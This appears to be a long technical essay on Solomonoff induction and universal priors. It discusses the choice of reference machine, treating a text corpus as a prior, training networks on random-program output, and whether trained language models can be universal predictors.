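A machine can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. A machine with the masses of the chemical elements built in contains information about the world and has special cases, but evidence supports them. The machine that predicts 5 after 1, 2, 4 is small and contains no information about the world, but no evidence supports its bias toward 5.

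### Small machines and short interpreters

We can't measure how small a machine is without choosing a language to describe it in, and the machine's own language is unsuitable. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) describes a universal machine that reads one bit, then restarts if the bit is 0 or runs another machine, U, if the bit is 1. This machine needs only one bit to imitate itself, however complicated U is.

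A small machine can also be badly biased, like the one that prints zeros unless its input begins with a million 1s. Limiting a machine's size prevents long random strings from being built into it, but still allows simple biases.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter call a machine natural if it doesn't make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings appear simple. They point to assembly language, the low-level code into which other programming languages are translated. Someone could invent a language in which "print j" prints a long random string, but the program's assembly version would have to contain the whole string. The same problem can arise in the processor, though, because its designers could have wired the string into the hardware. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this is clearly not a natural design, which is a reasonable judgement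 but not a formal test.

They suggest a formal test in which a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone has agreed on beforehand, but nobody has agreed on one. They acknowledge that the definition becomes circular if we pick the most natural machine as the reference. They argue that the exact choice matters little, because any two natural machines should have short interpreters for each other.

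Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider adding the reverse requirement, that the candidate machine also have a short interpreter for the reference machine. This would exclude the machine that waits for a million 1s, but they conclude that such requirements still leave the reference machine to be chosen.

Even if everyone agreed on Tromp's machine, we would still have to decide how short an interpreter must be. A limit of 840 bits in each direction might let in Brainfuck and other minimal languages. It would probably also let in the machine that predicts 5 after 1, 2, 4, which has a short description and needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. A limit below ten bits would exclude that machine, along with almost every independently designed language. The test therefore limits the size of a bias in bits, but always lets some bias through.

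A corpus is neither small nor free of special cases. It takes up trillions of bits even when compressed, and software licences and famous speeches get short codes only because the corpus contains so many copies of them.

### Changes of description

Even simple priors break invariance. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. With no other information, we might treat all possibilities as equally likely. If the possibilities are the totals, from 0 to 1,000 black balls, then after 999 black balls the last one is black with probability 1000/1001. If they are the sequences of 1,000 colours, the probability is still 1/2, as it was before the first draw.

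Regrouping the categories causes a similar problem. If we sort ravens into black and non-black and treat all proportions as equally likely, we expect half of them to be black. If we sort them into black, white and coloured, we expect a third, although the question about black ravens hasn't changed. A prior that no regrouping could affect would be worse. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, after a run of black ravens it would assign probability 1 to the next one being black.

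They report that the universal prior is approximately invariant in both respects. The invariance theorem may explain this. A rule that translates one description into another has a program of fixed length, so the translation changes code lengths by at most a constant. The prior still depends on the machine.

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how an odd vocabulary can affect that constant. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives a version in which "grue" means green until the year 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the opposite. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2020 and then blue". But in a language that starts with grue and bleen, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue", and the first one needs the date. Emeralds found before 2020 fit both hypotheses. Emeralds have stayed green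 since then, but a later date restores the puzzle. A machine with this vocabulary needn't be large or contain any long string, so the tests for size and special cases may not exclude it.

A corpus isn't invariant to re-encoding either. Shifting every letter in a corpus twelve places along the alphabet preserves its information, and an ideal inductor would need only a short program to undo the shift. But a model trained on ordinary text assigns the shifted version much lower probability, and McCoy and colleagues found that even o1 did better on the more common shift of 13 than on a shift of 12.

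### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them. The weights would have to favour natural machines, and Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, a machine with a million random bits built in can imitate a natural machine using one extra bit of program, but a natural machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it.

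Müller turns this difference into a random walk from machine to machine. Fixing the first bit of a universal machine's input gives a new machine that reads the remaining bits. For at least one value of the first bit, the new machine is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or chooses by coin flip if both values give a universal machine, and then repeats the step. It moves at once from the machine with the million random bits to the natural machine, but going back would require choosing a million particular bits. If the walk spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine, regardless of where it started, those fractions could serve as weights.

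The walk has no such fractions. Müller constructs a series of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which Mi reads i bits. If they are all 0, Mi runs U on the rest of the input. If not, it continues as the next machine in the series. The chance of reaching U is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3, so the chance of never reaching it is

(1 − 1/2)·(1 − 1/4)·(1 − 1/8)·… ≈ 0.289.

A walk starting at M1 therefore has about a 29% chance of following the series forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

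Stable fractions do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine switches to running U whenever a certain word appears in its input. If the word has ten bits, U gets a weight of at least 1/1024. But this set depends on the choice of word and of U, and the average was supposed to remove that kind of choice.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. A computable rule can rename strings, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. Applying such a rule to the output of every machine turns each universal machine into another universal machine and preserves the pattern of which machines imitate which. An average based only on that pattern must therefore give a string the same probability as its renamed versions. Such rules can turn any string into infinitely many others. Infinitely many equal probabilities add up to more than 1 unless they are all zero,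 so every string would have probability zero.

By the same argument, no smaller set of machines is uniquely natural. If a set has stable fractions, renaming its machines' outputs gives a different set with the same fractions, and the pattern of imitation gives no reason to prefer either set.

Renaming corresponds to a choice that scientists face in practice. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, they must first write it as a string, and they could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the additive constants must fail. That goes further than the theorems, which are about the random walk. Someone could still defend one way of writing down the state because it suits the laws of physics, but the resulting machine would then have information about the world built into it.

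### The search for a natural machine

In 2009 Hutter called the formal identification of natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. He suggested either listing favourable properties and showing that some machine has them all or, more ambitiously, finding a single best machine. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) still lists the problem as open, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter said no answer was in sight.

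Young gives a partial answer in the paper on hierarchical Solomonoff induction. Young proves that if a list of lower-semicomputable semimeasures includes every universal prior, then the weighted averages of the list are exactly the universal priors. The weights can be any positive numbers that add up to at most 1 and that some program can approximate from below. We can obtain any given universal prior, including that of the machine with a million random bits, by putting nearly all the weight on a very similar prior and using the rest to cancel the difference.

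Averaging therefore doesn't narrow the choice unless something also restricts the weights. Young concludes that if some machines are especially suitable for induction, their class can't allow arbitrary weights. A definition of "natural" would then have to restrict the weights, but Young's conclusion doesn't specify how. Müller's random walk would have provided a restriction if it had converged to a stationary distribution.

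### Writing a belief into a universal prior

A lemma by Leike and Hutter shows how much freedom universality leaves. Let ξ be a universal mixture and let ρ be any lower-semicomputable semimeasure. Let q and q′ be fractions that add up to at most 1, with q greater than zero and q′ at least zero. Then

ξ′ = q·ξ + q′·ρ

is also a universal mixture. To prove it, multiply every weight in ξ by q and add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, the weights still add up to at most 1, and a program can still approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments that respond to actions, but the proof works in the same way for sequences.

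We can use the lemma to build a prior with a belief that a million digits of evidence can't change. Let ρ agree with ξ on the first million digits and then predict only zeros, and let ξ′ = 0.999ρ + 0.001ξ. The first million digits can't change these weights, so ξ′ then predicts that the next digit is zero with probability at least 99.9%.

If the next digit is a 1, ξ′ loses about 10 bits more than ξ, and from then on it makes the same predictions as ξ. Universality ensures recovery from an unsupported belief, but a universal prior can still contain one. An agent that chooses its own actions may never recover. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes any departure from a given policy look disastrous, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects tolerable rewards from it.

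### Prior knowledge in the machine

Solomonoff came to regard the freedom to choose a reference machine as useful. *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* returns to the earlier idea of the machine as a "Necessary Feature" through which users supply what they know. It lists subjectivity, along with completeness, incomputability and diversity, as one of four features that make it possible to build a very general problem-solving machine. On this view, a user who knows something relevant has no reason to want an uninformed reference machine.

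This approach is appealing because built-in knowledge can greatly shorten programs that use it while lengthening others only slightly. Suppose defining the sine function takes 300 bits on a compact machine. Someone who studies tides adds an instruction for it and reserves 1/32 of the instruction codes, so that using the function takes 5 bits. A hypothesis about tides that needs the function becomes 295 bits shorter. Every other instruction becomes longer by log2(32/31), or about 0.05 bits, so an unrelated program of 1,000 instructions grows by about 46 bits.

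An instruction set doesn't show why its instructions were chosen. The user may have added the sine function because of years of tidal measurements or out of habit, and the machine is the same either way. If the user adds the function because of certain measurements and then tests the hypothesis on those same measurements, the user counts the evidence twice.

When prior knowledge consists of past observations, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend putting it before the data, so that the inductor reads the knowledge y and then the new data x. In the extreme case, y would contain all scientific knowledge, and they expect that the choice of reference machine would then have little effect on most predictions.

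This remedy works for biases that show up while the inductor is reading y, because y corrects them before x begins, but it doesn't work for every machine. Let ρ agree with ξ up to the end of y and then predict only zeros. Specifying where y ends takes few bits, so mixing ρ and ξ as before gives a machine with short interpreters in both directions. This machine predicts all of science exactly as well as the original, then assigns zeros a probability close to 1. Nobody would choose it in practice, but to exclude it we need the definition of "natural" that the remedy was meant to avoid.

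For the machines that people would choose, the remedy replaces the choice of machine with a choice of body of knowledge. Someone has to decide which journals y includes, whether retracted papers stay in and what counts as science. Physics textbooks from 1900 and 2000 lead to different predictions about how far the Sun bends starlight. By the construction of V_D, each version of y corresponds to its own universal machine. The choice of y can also affect predictions much more than the choice between compact machines. Interpreters between such machines take hundreds or thousands of bits, whereas a body of knowledge can shift predictions by about as many bits as it contains.

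The exchange may still be worthwhile, because people can check the claims in y against observations and remove those that fail, which they can't do with a machine's basic vocabulary. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe an ideal agent for which nobody has to select y, because it has used Solomonoff's method from birth and its history already contains everything it has observed. A scientific library, by contrast, contains only what people decided to write and keep.

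### What a corpus is evidence of

The best argument for a large language model's training corpus is that it is probably the closest thing in practice to putting all scientific knowledge before the data. If a learned prior favours 100 °C over 90 °C as the boiling point of water at sea level, it does so because of texts that ultimately rest on measurements. An uninformed prior would not be fairer to the two temperatures in any useful sense. If "neutral" means favouring hypotheses only for reasons connected with evidence, even a highly informed prior could be neutral.

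A corpus records what people wrote, copied and kept, which is a poor guide to how often things happen. Newspapers report plane crashes and rarely mention safe landings. Training weights a source by how often it appears in the training data, which also depends on the proportions that developers choose. Nothing in this process makes the frequency of a claim match its probability of being true.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages about who built the pyramids, and 6,000 of them repeat a theory from a few popular books that visitors from another planet did. After a prompt that mentions only the topic, an ideal predictor of this text would give the theory a probability of 60%, which is correct as a prediction about the next page. But the 6,000 pages are almost no evidence about who built the pyramids, because their writers would have written much the same whether or not the theory was true.

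Now consider a true fact that is rarely written down. A town's archive holds the only correct record of the date on which a bridge opened. A popular book gives a different date, and 998 web pages repeat it. Frequency favours the wrong date by 999 to 1, or about 10 bits. Suppose that archives of this kind are right 99% of the time and such books 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that one of the two dates is correct. The odds in favour of the archive are then

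(0.99 × 0.10) to (0.01 × 0.90),

which is 11 to 1, or about 3.5 bits. The 998 copies add nothing, because their writers didn't check the date. Counting pages therefore gives odds that are off by more than 13 bits. Deduplication would help if the pages were exact copies, but not if each writer had retold the story in different words.

Without the popular book, the rarity of the correct date would do much less harm. Once a prompt had identified the bridge, only the archive's record would fit, and an ideal mixture would predict the date from it. A real network might not learn such a rare fact, as Huang and colleagues found with rare tasks, but that failure would come from the network's limited capacity. Copying causes the more serious distortion because it makes one error count as many independent reports.

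An ideal inductor could correct some of this from the corpus itself. Its hypotheses would include accounts of how the pages came to exist, and copying from the book predicts their shared wording far better than writers consulting separate records. It could also learn that archives tend to agree with one another and that the book contains other mistakes. A trained network may learn some of these patterns where they help it predict text. But its log loss depends on the text that follows. If a page begins by praising the theory about the pyramids, the best prediction is that the praise will continue, whatever the network could infer about who built them.

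Even the most capable reader could not settle every question from the corpus alone. Suppose that under one hypothesis, the theory about the pyramids is false and its supporters repeat it anyway. Under another, the theory is true and the experts are mistaken, but everyone writes exactly the same pages. If both hypotheses give the corpus the same probability, reading it leaves their relative odds unchanged. An ideal inductor would favour whichever had the shorter code on U, so its preference would still depend on the choice of machine after trillions of words.

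The third premise is therefore true, but it doesn't make a corpus different in kind from a machine, because every reference machine also favours some hypotheses without evidence. In the compact machines people have designed, these preferences are worth at most thousands of bits. A corpus can introduce far larger ones, but it also contains a lot of real information, and we can't tell which preferences are warranted from the size of the corpus or how often claims appear in it.

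## Training on the output of random programs

Developers could avoid the accidental preferences of human text by generating a corpus instead. If they feed random bits to a universal machine and train a network on the output, the best possible network makes the same predictions as that machine's universal prior, by the mixture result. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues became the first to train networks this way.

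### The machine and its limits

Nobody can sample from the universal prior exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything and others never stop printing. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They prove that estimates from such samples approach the universal prior as the limits and the number of samples grow.

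Their machine, BrainPhoque, is a variant of Brainfuck. Each memory cell holds a number from 0 to 16 and starts at 0. Of the seven instructions, two move a pointer left or right along the cells, two increase or decrease the current cell by 1, and one prints the cell's value. The last two are brackets that enclose a loop. The machine checks the current cell before each pass and leaves the loop if the cell holds 0.

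Four instructions are enough to print 1 forever: add 1, open a loop, print, close the loop. If the sampler draws each instruction uniformly from the seven, this program has probability 1/7^4 = 1/2,401, which corresponds to a code length of about 11 bits.

The sampler draws an instruction only when the machine reaches it, so it never draws the code inside skipped loops. It ignores unmatched brackets, so every program is valid. The step limit also caps program length, because a machine that runs for 1,000 steps can use at most 1,000 instructions. The training loss covers a program's output only up to where it stops, so a program that prints nothing adds nothing to the loss. Leaving out these programs has the same effect as rescaling a semimeasure so that its probabilities sum to 1.

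### What the networks learned

The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, Transformers and two kinds of recurrent network with an external memory, each in three sizes. The largest Transformer was tiny compared with language models, with six layers and 256 numbers representing each symbol. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

Since nobody can compute the universal prior's log loss, the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on it. They took the program behind each test output, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted log2(7), or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction that remained. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, although they received only the outputs. The universal prior's loss could still be lower than theirs, because the prior also includes the other programs that print the same output.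 For example, moving the pointer before running the four instructions above gives another program that prints 1 forever.

Larger networks had lower losses, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers also tested whether the networks had learned anything beyond patterns specific to one machine. They used two other kinds of data: 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and sequences from random sources in which the probability of the next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits. The Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though their gain in accuracy was small, and the LSTMs transferred best to the random sources.

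The Transformers were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On program outputs of 1,024 symbols, their predictions got worse soon after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. A universal prior's guarantee covers sequences of any length, so a predictor that fails just past its training length lacks the main benefit the data were meant to provide.

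### Why most random programs are dull

Only about one program in 5,000 produced output without a simple regular pattern. A specific 12-instruction program comes up about once in 14 billion (7^12) draws, while a loop that repeats one symbol needs only a few instructions and so comes up far more often. Correct sampling should produce this imbalance, because a universal prior favours short programs.

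An ideal inductor has the whole prior, so it loses nothing when most of the weight falls on dull programs, but a network learns only from samples. At a rate of one in 5,000, the 64 million training sequences would include about 13,000 interesting ones. Huang and colleagues found that small networks fail to learn sources that are too rare.

Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore built a better sampler. They drew programs uniformly, discarded those with boring output, and fitted a second-order Markov model to the rest, in which the probability of each instruction depends on the two before it. On average, the probability of the print instruction rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and that of each bracket fell to 0.07. Pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as adding 1 and then subtracting 1, almost disappeared. The share of interesting outputs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, which the researchers report as a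 137-fold increase. This shortens the code length of the whole class of interesting outputs by about seven bits.

The theorem on non-uniform sampling implies that the new prior is still the prior of some universal machine, as long as every instruction always has a nonzero probability. The networks described above were trained on data from the uniform sampler, so the 137-fold gain applies to the data and doesn't measure how much predictions would improve.

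In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how the sampler affects predictions. They trained two small Transformers together: a generator that wrote programs for a machine similar to Brainfuck, and a learner that predicted the programs' output. The generator earned a reward when a program's output would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to its recent training. They chose not to reward difficulty alone, because a program can make its output hard to predict by adding random bytes.

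For comparison, they trained learners on the same machine with a fixed sampler that drew instructions independently. The learners trained with the generator improved much faster at predicting text, images and music as computation increased. Neither group had trained on any such data, though the researchers did use text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. None of 164 million programs from the fixed sampler printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator had found all four kinds by round 512 of training. At the fixed sampler's rate, each would have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

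The learner trained with the generator could also work out unfamiliar tasks from examples in its prompt. It reversed strings with almost 100% accuracy after enough examples, whereas learners trained on the fixed sampler showed little sign of this ability. Both samplers used the same machine, so access to every program isn't enough by itself to produce the ability. These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

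### Random neural networks as programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces random programs with LSTMs that have random parameters. The method starts with a store of sequences, half of them random characters and half a single repeated character. At each step, a new random LSTM reads some of these sequences, and its outputs replace them. A Transformer trains on sequences drawn from the store. Some of these have passed through many random LSTMs, and each pass can add structure.

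Bloem proves that, with suitable LSTMs, the distribution after n + 2 passes dominates that of a universal machine run for n steps. But the fraction in the definition of dominance shrinks exponentially with n, so the proof doesn't extend to a machine without a time limit. Bloem accepts that calling the practical method universal is "a slight overstatement".

The Transformers trained on about 20 million random sequences of 512 characters. Bloem then tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the source code of Linux, and compared them with a Markov model that counts which characters follow which within the same stretch of text. The Transformers predicted the real data substantially better than the Markov model did, and larger ones did better still. They failed to beat it on most of the artificial sources, including one that repeatedly gives six random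 bits and then the same bits in reverse order. A short program can generate such data, so a universal predictor would soon learn the pattern, but Bloem's models did not.

Bloem also trained one of the models further on Wikipedia and on Linux code. It reached about the same loss as a model that started from random parameters, but needed about a million fewer training sequences. Its earlier training had used 20 million synthetic sequences, so the model would have to be reused about 20 times to save that many, ignoring the computation needed to generate them. After training on one dataset, the model also kept much of its ability to predict the others.

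The choice of machine mattered here too. Bloem tried BrainPhoque as the source, raising its limits by factors of up to 250, but the random LSTMs gave better results. At a factor of 50, generating a sequence took about as long with either source. The LSTMs may have done more computation in that time, because they run efficiently on graphics processors, or their random functions may happen to resemble text more closely.

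### Procedural data before text

Most recent work uses synthetic data only as a warm-up before ordinary text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used the output of simple algorithms, such as ones that sort a list or remove duplicates. A small model trained first on 2.1 million tokens of this data reached the same loss on web text with 45% fewer text tokens. The full text dataset had 655 million tokens, so each procedural token replaced about 140 text tokens. The reduction was 33% for program code, also with 2.1 million procedural tokens, and 14% for mathematics, with 10.4 million.

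Training on the output of different algorithms improved different skills. Training on balanced brackets raised a small network's accuracy from about 10% to 98% at retrieving an item from a long list. Training on a cellular automaton, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, helped most with adding numbers written backwards. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each sequence, the benefit vanished, so it came from the structure of the data rather than the symbol frequencies.

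Lee (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated training data with cellular automata whose update rules are random neural networks. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training converge up to 1.6 times as fast. It also helped more than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of text. Code benefited most from simpler automata, while mathematics and web text benefited most from more complex ones.

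Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on how much of this gain comes from the synthetic data. They first reproduced one of Lee's experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text. Warming up on automata lowered perplexity, a measure derived from log loss, by 5.4%, or about 0.08 bits per token. They then changed only the scale of the random initial values of the model's token representations. This lowered the perplexity of the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

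Stern and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons of synthetic and text warm-ups restarted the optimisation procedure between the two stages. In their experiments, such a restart made the text-only model worse, so it may have put text at a disadvantage in Lee's comparison.

Stern and colleagues then found that adding brackets or automata to a fixed amount of text still helps when there are only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting scale, but no longer helps at a billion. When the synthetic data instead take up part of a fixed computation budget, they never beat text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better. An 881-million-parameter model with a budget of 50 billion tokens gained nothing from using 1% of them for brackets or automata.

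These results don't directly overturn the savings that Jiang and colleagues found, because Stern and colleagues didn't test the same sorting and deduplication data. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came only from the size of the parameters. They shuffled the parameters within each layer of a warmed-up network, which preserves their sizes, and most of the benefit disappeared. But they ran this check on small networks and algorithmic tasks, so a better-chosen starting scale might still reduce the 45% saving on text.

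The order of the data also matters. Stern and colleagues found that models began to get worse at predicting the synthetic data as soon as training switched to text. The mixture result gives a reason to expect this decline, since only text contributes to the loss after the switch and nothing keeps any weight on the synthetic sources. When 5% of every batch was synthetic, the models kept the ability to predict synthetic data, but their predictions of text didn't improve significantly.

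### What each kind of corpus buys

A prior learned from generated data still depends on a machine, because someone has to choose the instructions, the sampler and the time limit. The experiments show that each choice can matter. If the time limit is 1,000 steps, a program that needs 1,001 steps before it prints anything is missing from the training data. The Markov sampler favours whatever its designers' filter classified as interesting. Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on random grammars, which did better than the learned generator on text and code but much worse on images, music and speech.

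Young presents hierarchical Solomonoff induction as the ideal way to learn from a universal machine's output. It would avoid relying on one machine, but someone would still have to choose the initial weights.

We can, however, write down the choices that determine a generated corpus. BrainPhoque has seven instructions and three limits, and its Markov sampler is a table of about 350 probabilities. At two decimal places, the table takes roughly 2,500 bits, about as long as an interpreter between compact machines. The second premise, that a corpus is a very large choice, is therefore false for a corpus like this one, even though its 64 million sequences contain up to 16 billion symbols. Researchers can also change one choice without changing the others, as Cowsik and colleagues did with the sampler. Developers can change the proportions of a text corpus, but nobody can list the sources it contains.

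Human text is better training data than the output of random programs for the subjects people care about. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many sources share, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which is particular to one world or dataset. More computation can yield more shared structure, but no random program will reliably supply the contingent information. Suppose a prompt contains a seven-letter place name whose spelling follows no rule. A predictor that treats every letter as equally likely needs 7 × log2(26), or about 33 bits, to encode the name the first time it appears. A model trained on text that mentions the place may need only a few bits.

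Random programs produce a broad range of patterns, but a finite network may not learn all of them, as Bloem's failure with reversed bits shows. Human text also has some breadth. When Bloem trained models on Wikipedia or Linux code, they got better at predicting other datasets too.

An ideal predictor trained on both text and the output of random programs would predict each almost as well as one trained on that source alone. If 5% of the training sequences came from random programs and the rest from text, its loss on a text document would exceed that of an ideal text-only predictor by at most log2(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits. On a program's output, its loss would exceed that of an ideal program-only predictor by at most log2(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. A real network has limited parameters and computation, so whatever it uses to learn one source is unavailable for the other.

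## Whether a trained network can be universal in the exact sense

A trained network is universal in the exact sense only if it dominates every lower-semicomputable semimeasure. No training data can make it do so, because the network is a program that always returns an answer. Several researchers nevertheless describe language models as approximately universal, which raises the question of how much of a universal prior's guarantee still holds for an approximation.

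### The argument from compression

Wan and Mei give the most direct argument in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. With arithmetic coding, a trained model can compress a string x to a code about as long as the model's log loss on x. Wan and Mei build a program from this code, the model, the number of decoding steps and a seed for a random number generator. The program decodes x and then samples a continuation from the model, so its output begins with x.

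Each seed gives a different program. Let M̄(x) be the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over these programs, where ℓ is a program's length. The universal prior M(x) is the same sum over all programs, so M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). When training lowers the model's loss on x, the code for x becomes shorter and M̄(x) rises.

The argument relies on an unusual reference machine. A model's parameters take billions of bits, which would make every one of these programs extremely long, so Wan and Mei put the parameters in the machine instead. M is then the universal prior of that machine. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, moving the parameters back into the programs would multiply M̄(x) by about 2^(−128 billion).

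Even on that machine, the proof doesn't show that M̄ comes close to M. The inequality would also hold if we replaced the language model with a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, even after a million zeros. Training also can't raise M̄ for every string, because the model's probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1. It raises M̄ for strings that resemble the corpus and lowers it for others.

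Wan and Mei also calculate M̄'s prediction for the next token. It is approximately the model's prediction multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token, so the factor cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. M̄ therefore predicts like the model, as we would expect from how they built M̄. The calculation doesn't show whether M also predicts like the model.

Wan and Mei then explain in-context learning with the theorem that M's predictions converge to those of any computable source. But *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that this theorem is about the ideal predictor and doesn't automatically extend to Transformers. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction altogether.

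*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* more cautiously describes the distribution of vast, diverse training data as "approximately universal". It predicts that networks will approach a universal predictor as capacity and data grow, but states that the gap is still large and will never reach zero.

A network's architecture might contribute to this approximation before training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that wide networks with random parameters are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs in some ways, but nobody has shown that this bias extends to all short programs.

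### What the corpus changes

The three-part division of a network's loss in *Algorithmic Compression* helps to locate the effect of the corpus. Let μ be the source of the data, M the universal prior and π the network. For any sequence x that the source can produce,

log2(1/π(x)) = log2(1/μ(x)) + log2(μ(x)/M(x)) + log2(M(x)/π(x)).

The three terms, averaged over sequences from μ, are the source's entropy, the regret of the universal prior (its excess loss over the source), and the approximation gap between M and the network.

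*Algorithmic Compression* writes the gap as an average over sequences drawn from M, which can't be negative. But the three parts add up exactly only if we average all of them over μ, and the gap can then be negative. Suppose a source of text has an entropy of 1,000 bits per document, a compact machine's universal prior needs 1,400 bits on average, and a network trained on similar text needs 1,050. The regret is then 400 bits and the gap is −350 bits, because the network has already learned from its corpus much of what the prior must learn from the document.

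The corpus affects only the gap. Entropy depends on the source, and regret depends on the source and the reference machine. But if we build the corpus into the machine, as in the construction of V_D, the universal prior might need only 1,030 bits. The regret is then 30 bits and the gap is 20, although the network still needs 1,050. We therefore learn little from a small gap unless we know which machine defines M.

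### A sequence for every predictor

In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the main obstacle back to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that an inductive method be computable and that it eventually detect every computable pattern, then proved that no method can meet both requirements.

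To prove this, we apply the construction that ruled out a program for M_U to any computable predictor p of binary digits. We build a sequence z by always choosing the digit to which p gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The log loss of p is then at least one bit per digit, so p gives the first n digits of z a probability of at most 2^(−n). If p outputs a single guess for each digit instead of probabilities, we choose the opposite of each guess, and p is always wrong.

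The sequence z is computable, because the procedure needs only p and a comparison. Some K-bit program therefore prints z on U, and M_U gives the first n digits a probability of at least 2^(−K). The ratio of p's probability to M_U's is at most 2^(K−n), which goes to zero as n grows. So p doesn't dominate M_U and isn't universal in the exact sense.

Laplace's rule for coin tosses is an example. With 1 for heads, both digits start with a probability of 1/2, and the construction picks 0 when the digits are equally likely. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next digit is 1. This makes the probabilities equal again, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2.

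For a language model, we construct a sequence z by choosing the least likely token at each step. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that token's probability is at most 1/65,536, so the model loses at least 16 bits per token, which is no better than treating all tokens as equally likely. If the model were a mixture that gave z any positive weight, its total loss on z would stay below a fixed limit. Every trained network therefore gives no weight to at least one computable source, so the premise that a corpus is a choice of machine fails in its exact form.

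We could add z to the predictor as another hypothesis, but the enlarged predictor would have a new sequence of the same kind. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many such hypotheses greatly increases the computation without removing the problem.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that the sequence z, which reverses each prediction of the predictor p, needs a program only slightly longer than p's. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have a program of about n bits or more, because a much shorter predictor would fail on its own z, which is one of those sequences. The result also holds if we measure complexity by computing time, because reversing a prediction takes almost no time.

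Predictors of about n bits that learn all these sequences exist. Legg's predictor is given the number h of programs of up to n bits that keep printing forever. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols, then copies the next symbol from one that matches the data. For large enough k, these h programs are exactly the ones that print forever, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. But no general method can find h, so proving that the predictor exists doesn't tell us how to build it.

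For a network with 128 billion bits of parameters, Legg's result sets a ceiling of about 128 billion bits, plus the length of the code that runs the network. The result doesn't guarantee that the network will learn even the sequences with 100-bit programs.

### Fixed context and positive probabilities

A network with a fixed context window fails on much simpler sequences, such as one zero and a 1, then two zeros and a 1, then three zeros and a 1, and so on. A short program prints this sequence, so a universal prior's total loss on it is bounded. But if a network can use only the last 1,000 symbols, its window contains only zeros once a run has passed 1,000 zeros. The network then gives the same probabilities at every step until the next 1.

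If the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to a 1 in this situation, then on a run of 10,000 zeros followed by a 1, it loses about 13 bits on the last 9,000 zeros and about 10 bits on the 1. The total loss grows without limit as the run gets longer.

Finite precision causes a similar problem for networks with a running memory, such as LSTMs. A memory of 16,000 bits has at most 2^16,000 states, so the network can't count indefinitely. No sequence could come close to that length in practice, but exact universality covers sequences of every length.

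A language model gives every text a positive probability, at least in exact arithmetic. Its last step is a softmax, which converts each token's score s into a probability by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all tokens. Since e^s is always positive, no token gets a probability of zero.

This avoids one serious failure. Li and Teng give an example in which a learner must model a fair coin as either always landing tails or landing heads a quarter of the time. If every toss in the training data is tails, the learner chooses the first model and suffers an infinite loss when heads comes up. A training set of any size has some chance of being all tails, so the expected loss is infinite.

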